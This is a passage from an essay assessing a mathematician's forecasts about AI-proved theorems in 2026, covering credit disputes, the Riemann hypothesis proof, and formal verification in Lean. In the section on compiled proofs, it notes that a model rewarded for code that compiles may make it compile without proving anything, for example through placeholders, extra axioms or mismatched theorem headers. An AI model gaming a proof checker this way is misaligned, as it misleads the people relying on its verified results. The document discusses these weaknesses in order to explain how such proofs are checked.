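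### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a blowup result for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. Their work was the source of the rumour. They had used models from several companies, including OpenAI, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from what the pair had entered into the models.

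OpenAI acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler problem with an outside force came first. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but wrote that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI laboratory's tools on unpublished discoveries.

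Naskręcki said he did not know all the details. He had looked at the solutions and found them neither identical nor completely separate. He thought ideas could have been borrowed through training, but pointed out that research groups working on the same problem often reach similar solutions independently. His caution is reasonable because both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a singularity by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, but the combined force in their version was rough. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth. Two groups starting from the same papers would produce related proofs even if neither saw the other's drafts, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing. OpenAI's own admission is the better reason to keep the question open.

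According to WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026), Naskręcki said in a lecture on 16 September that if AI can take what researchers supply and finish the job for them, such suspicions may lead them to hide their work from it and even talk less to each other.

He also expected the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, to take many weeks to work out whom to credit. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money for Navier–Stokes. The institute had the same difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis and on 3 December still did not know whom to pay, according to Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*.

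Overall, Naskręcki considered Navier–Stokes clearly a win for humans working with machines. That describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's project well, but it fits OpenAI's less closely, because there people chose the problems and directed the agents, and the agents found the missing mathematical step. The central idea, though, came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had made little use of AI. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

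### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2025, Naskręcki told PAP, "No current model will figure out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis." The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean and also covered a more general form of the hypothesis. Few people had expected it that week. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion had asked him the night before whether it would take AI "several more years". A strong hint had come earlier, when AI proved that the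 zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line, improving on the classical bound of 1/2.

Naskręcki accepted the proof at once. In Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026), he called it correct but very hard to understand and far from ideal in form. He said mathematicians still lacked a deep understanding of its ideas and compared reading it to watching alien species of animals. He also saw the proof as a "great and deep structural change" in mathematics.

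His 2025 statement still holds if taken literally. Only a proof by a model available in August 2025 would refute it, and Alpöge's proof came 15 months later with the help of a newer model. That reading also makes it a very safe prediction, because nobody was claiming that o4-mini or Grok 4 could produce such a proof.

His reason for the forecast was much bolder. He said AI is good at combining existing knowledge, "but it cannot create new concepts". He didn't limit this claim to current models or a particular date, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what AI therefore couldn't prove. The proof could mean that AI can create new concepts, or that existing concepts were enough to prove the hypothesis, which would make it a bad example. It is also possible that Alpöge supplied any new concepts, since Naskręcki described the proof as the product of a fairly complicated interaction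 with the model. Until mathematicians understand the argument, nobody can say which explanation is right.

### Can AI create new concepts?

In his September interview, Naskręcki warned that a flood of AI proofs was about to arrive. His forecast came true 23 days later, on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers that together solved over 300 important open problems. One of the papers proved Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard methods give, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist.

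Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. She considered the strange recursive construction in OpenAI's proof completely new. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), also quotes her complaint that the paper reads like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and mentions earlier results by name without properly explaining them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result on the problem when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

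Her opinion is the best evidence against Naskręcki's limit, because few people were better placed to recognise a new idea in that field. But she formed it within a day or so, when apparently no human yet understood the proof, and a construction that looks new on first reading may turn out to derive from a known one.

Other evidence favours Naskręcki. The Navier–Stokes proof extended a human idea. According to Geekweek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*, many of the October papers joined concepts from distant branches of mathematics and drew on more knowledge than any one person could have. That sounds like the combining of existing knowledge that he praised AI for in 2025.

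But he had not expected AI to combine ideas on this scale. If the October papers are recombination, it is a kind he had thought only people could do. His 2025 slides listed joining two completely separate areas of mathematics among the things models could not do. He had also told PAP that people's advantage lay in experiences such as a walk or a play, because connections between unrelated fields produce ideas "that AI has no access to".

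The claim may also become impossible to refute, because almost any proof, including most proofs by people, looks like a combination of older ideas once someone has explained it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each success by naming something AI has not done yet. To his credit, Naskręcki named his example in advance, but he never said what would count as a new concept.

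One reasonable standard is a definition or construction that other mathematicians adopt because it makes further problems easier. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own work, a theorem he ranks as his second best although its proof takes only a few pages after even easier preliminaries. His achievement was finding the right setup, which would not be reflected in a count of proved theorems. By this standard, the major AI proofs of 2026 are an incomplete test, because people had posed the questions and supplied the definitions in them. The construction in the Unique Games proof could still meet the standard if complexity theorists come to understand it and use it elsewhere.

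The claim that AI cannot create new concepts is probably false, and Moshkovitz's reading is the main reason to think so. A weaker claim is still plausible, that most of what AI has proved so far rests on concepts that people invented. Naskręcki seems to no longer hold the stronger claim. In November 2026 he said that models would probably soon make discoveries completely autonomously, though this time he gave no date.

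## Naskręcki on computer-checked proof and the work of mathematicians

Naskręcki planned to combine language models with computer-checked proof well before AI had proved any famous conjecture. His plan for student research at Poznań, *Eksperymentalne wsparcie tworzenia nowej matematyki z wykorzystaniem metod generatywnych i uczenia maszynowego*, probably dates from early 2025, since its newest references are from late December 2024. It describes models that write proofs in Lean or in Coq, a similar but older language. The compiler rejects any proof with a faulty step, so people can let a model try many proofs and keep the ones that pass. He thought this made some mathematical exploration resemble Go or chess.

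The students were to build small and medium-sized models, train them on problems written by people and by machines, and enter a competition. Naskręcki expected the training data to be one of the hardest parts. He also credited language models with producing "truly new" mathematical arguments, which went further than his statement that summer that AI could not create new concepts. The two statements are compatible only because a new argument can consist entirely of old concepts.

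His 2025 slides use AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry system, to show how guessing and checking fit together. A symbolic engine derives every fact it can from a diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a point or a line and the engine runs again. One olympiad solution found this way took 109 logical steps. In the same slides, Naskręcki forecast that a reasoning model would completely prove "some serious mathematical hypothesis" by 2028, and this came true in 2026. He also noted that only Fermat's Last Theorem still lacked a formal proof on a well-known list of 100 theorems. It had one by October 2026, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026), by Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres.

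On 6 October 2025, Naskręcki and Ken Ono, one of the judges at the Berkeley meeting, published a comment in Nature Physics, *Mathematical discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). They discuss AI both as a way to automate proofs and as a support for mathematicians' creativity. Eight months later in Nature, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI augments human creativity in mathematics instead of displacing it. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mathematical discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*, Naskręcki and Ono also stress that academic mathematicians should help shape how science uses the technology responsibly. Naskręcki later gave a reason for not leaving this to the companies when he said, after the Navier–Stokes result, that OpenAI had wanted the publicity and did not particularly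 care about developing mathematics.

### What a compiled proof guarantees

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 160 pages long, and in September 2026 PAP suggested to Naskręcki that checking it for hallucinations would take months. He replied that Lean had changed the situation. Until a few months earlier, he said, models' proofs had been mindless scribbling that nobody had a right to believe, but now models could write the formal version as well. If the code runs, he told Nauka w Polsce, "we have final certainty" that the solution has no gap, and people need only check that the theorem's header is accurate. He added that mathematicians had not yet worked out good practice for reviewing such proofs.

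A Lean theorem consists of a header, which states the claim, followed by a proof. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each step of the proof against the rules of logic, but it cannot check whether the header states what its author meant.

Subtraction shows how a header can go wrong. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so the result stops at zero, and 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to know whether √2 is a fraction x/y. That would require positive whole numbers with x² = 2y², or equivalently x² − 2y² = 0. A careless author might write this in Lean as:

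`∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x^2 - 2*y^2 = 0`

The formula looks like the claim that √2 is a fraction, which has been known to be false since antiquity. But Lean will accept a proof of it with x = y = 1, because its subtraction on natural numbers makes 1 − 2 equal 0. The proof is logically valid, but the theorem is about Lean's subtraction, not √2. Writing x² = 2y², or declaring x and y as integers, would fix the formula. A number theorist who knows Lean would notice the problem in seconds, but a header that depends on hundreds of specialised definitions has many more places where the same kind of mistake could go unnoticed.

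Naskręcki's rule also puts slightly too much trust in the code itself. Lean will compile a file that contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, though it prints a warning. An author can also declare an extra axiom, an assumption that needs no proof, and derive the theorem from it. Lean's kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's main developer, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in the kernel, the kind that can let it accept a proof of something false.

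These possibilities matter more when an AI writes the code, because a model rewarded for code that compiles may find a way to make it compile without proving anything. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard advises running some tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it. He noted that nobody had yet done so systematically for many of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October.

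About 45% of those papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader who assumed the code proved each main theorem would have been wrong in about one case in eight. Naskręcki's header check would catch all of these cases if someone carried it out.

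Naskręcki is stricter in his own work than in the interview. *Native first-order arithmetic* (Naskręcki, 2026) presents an online library of number theory with 4,318 checked results, including Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is a sum of four squares. Two separate programs check the proofs, one of them in Lean. He states what each group of results does not prove. In the entry on arithmetic modulo a prime, for instance, he warns that the table of inverses lists zero as its own inverse purely by convention, which is the same kind of trap as the subtraction.

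### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof was a severe test of this approach because it had 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too many for anyone to have read in time to say anything useful about it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

The header was the easy part because Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. It requires every zero to have real part 1/2, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also exempts the number 1, because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.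 Since the statement was older than the proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to the proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, ran the rest of the checks with Claude Code and recorded them as they happened in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the end of the first afternoon, every file had compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out placeholders and extra assumptions. Lean's kernel then rechecked all the files. After that, nanoda, a kernel written by other people in a different programming language, accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

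A bug in one kernel would therefore not have been enough to let a false proof through. Two of the other checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the bare proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, helped check an Anthropic proof, but this matters little here because it only ran the checkers, and dozens of other people compiled the files and got the same export.

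A version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length of the first, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The number of lines in a Lean proof is evidently a poor guide to how much mathematics it contains.

This supports what Naskręcki said in September, although the community did considerably more than compile the code. The circumstances were also close to ideal for formal verification, because the theorem was famous, its statement was short and already vetted, and hundreds of people wanted to know the answer. A proof of an obscure lemma about newly defined objects would have none of these advantages.

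### Must people understand mathematics to use it?

In the September interview, Naskręcki said that human understanding of the Navier–Stokes proof was still poor and that mathematicians could spend years analyzing it. He asked whether people must understand mathematics to use it and whether people must be the ones to develop it, and he left both questions open.

The first question has a fairly clear answer if using mathematics means relying on a theorem. For decades number theorists have proved results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation is true. For example, a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 is fast and never wrong on that assumption. Once the checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, the assumption was no longer needed, and it made no difference that hardly anyone understood the argument. Hales would probably be content with that, since he values mathematics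 for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Mathematicians also use proofs as a source of methods, though, and for that a certificate is no help. Somebody has to find the ideas in the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide published online under the name "nasqret", apparently Naskręcki's own handle, is an early attempt. It divides the proof into 14 components and links each one to the lines of Lean that carry it out. The overall plan turns out to have three stages:

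1. Arithmetic gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The bound is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds throughout intervals that stretch from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push those sums above the bound somewhere in such an interval, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that reflects zeros across the line, so there are none to the left either, apart from the known exceptions.

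According to the guide, the first stage is the difficult one, because it draws on several advanced theories that link number theory to symmetry. A mathematician can follow this outline in a minute and still have no idea why the bound is true. But the guide appeared almost immediately, and it suggests that a proof written by a machine does not have to stay hard to understand if people are willing to work on it.

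Whether people must develop mathematics is harder to settle, but some of Lean's leading experts think people should at least decide how to organise it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) object to calls to put the whole subject into Lean as fast as possible now that AI can do the work. They welcome a coordinated effort but expect a hasty one to "do lasting damage".

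### An AI called Daniel

Naskręcki's warning that mathematicians may hide their work from an AI that can finish it for them was part of a darker story he told at an AI conference in Poland on 16 September 2026. He asked whether there would still be mathematicians in five, ten or twenty years. In the story, an AI called Daniel has absorbed every paper in the main online preprint archive and solves a seemingly impossible problem in 100 hours, much as OpenAI's system had just done.

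In the most pessimistic version, as WP Tech reports it, machines then solve problems, publish the proofs and review them without people. Nobody understands the intermediate steps, so people lose access to the results. There are fewer mathematicians with each solved problem. Eventually, a hallucinating AI may mistake a passage of Homer's Odyssey for an equation and build it into a proof without anyone noticing the error.

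Three days earlier, Naskręcki had said that code that compiles gives final certainty. Lean's kernel would reject the Odyssey, however few mathematicians were left. If Daniel and its reviewers write everything in Lean, and the checkers are sound, his ending cannot happen as he described it.

It could happen to proofs in ordinary prose. More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code, and three of those have already been retracted because of a sign error. A language model that reviews such a paper may well have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto (not the Daniel of the talk), described the problem human readers face in an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026. In two months of the previous autumn, he had counted 12 or 13 new preprints in algebraic geometry that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another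 of the Millennium Prize problems, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style made it clear to him that language models had written them. He used to dismiss such papers in ten seconds, but now he needed several minutes, and in the worst case he had to read to the middle to find the first meaningless statement.

Litt expected this to be a problem mainly in areas where formalisation was not yet practical. Those areas have shrunk since then, as the Riemann proof shows. He also worried that a student might use a model to fill in one key step and get it wrong, leaving a paper that is 99% right but worthless. Lean would catch that error, but only if somebody formalises the paper.

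The scenario could also come true inside Lean, through the headers. Naskręcki's guarantee depends on people who read the header and know what it should contain, and his story removes those people. Machines that invent their own concepts would also write the definitions. A faulty definition, like the careless formula about √2, would compile, and so would thousands of later theorems that relied on it. Those theorems would be true of the objects as defined but would not mean what their titles suggested. Reviewing machines might detect the fault, but no kernel would force them to. So the talk and the interview are consistent if one takes the Odyssey as a joke and the loss of competent readers as the real danger.

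Marcin Marciniak, dean of mathematics, physics and computer science at the University of Gdańsk, is less worried about AI in general. In naTemat's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, published five days after the talk, he warned against taking dark visions too literally and said they tend to appear when a company is about to launch a new model. That is a fair reason to discount warnings from companies, but not from Naskręcki, because he isn't selling a model.

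### What is left for mathematicians

In August 2025 Naskręcki told Science in Poland that he expected AI to take over the routine part of mathematics. There would be "no more cutting coupons", his phrase for adding details to existing theories. Once models could solve everything in Tier 4, he said, people would be left only with "new, crazy mathematical ideas". He expected mathematics to return to its roots, by which he meant bold questions and unconventional solutions, and people to have the advantage because they draw on experiences outside mathematics.

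He wanted schools to change for the same reason. He called the traditional system a Prussian model for training obedient soldiers, and said that society now needed people who think independently and take risks. His suggestions for teaching have since become more practical. The abstract of his May 2026 AI Safety Poland talk, *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI*, raises the possibility of combining AI with interactive notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, and with the flipped classroom, where students study the material at home and solve problems in class. He also promised to discuss whether "the end of scientific institutions is upon us".

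Litt was more sceptical than Naskręcki both about what models could do at the time and about any special human gift. He granted that mathematicians develop philosophies and analogies he had not seen in models, but suggested that this "mystical aspect" might just be a way of compressing what one has read. He thought a new technique was arguably a hundred known things put together. He saw AI's main obstacle, in mathematics as in other work, as its inability to work on one task for months. The events of 2026 fit his explanation better than Naskręcki's. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system started from published ideas and used thousands of agents over several days, with no walks or plays to draw on.

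By September 2026 Naskręcki's advice had changed. Asked about the Navier–Stokes result, he told Nauka w Polsce that mathematicians still had a role and that this was the moment to join in "very intensively". He said some fields were already moving much faster and new ones were beginning to appear. A few days later he reported that some of his colleagues were starting to think that classical mathematics, done entirely without AI tools, would soon lose its point.

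He had also recommended the tools in 2025, as well-qualified assistants. But he then expected people to matter because they could do something AI could not, an argument that weakened with every major proof of 2026. His later advice doesn't depend on AI having such a limit. However, mathematicians who work intensively with a company's model give that company their unfinished ideas, which is how the story of Daniel begins. Naskręcki has not said how they can follow his advice without risking those ideas.
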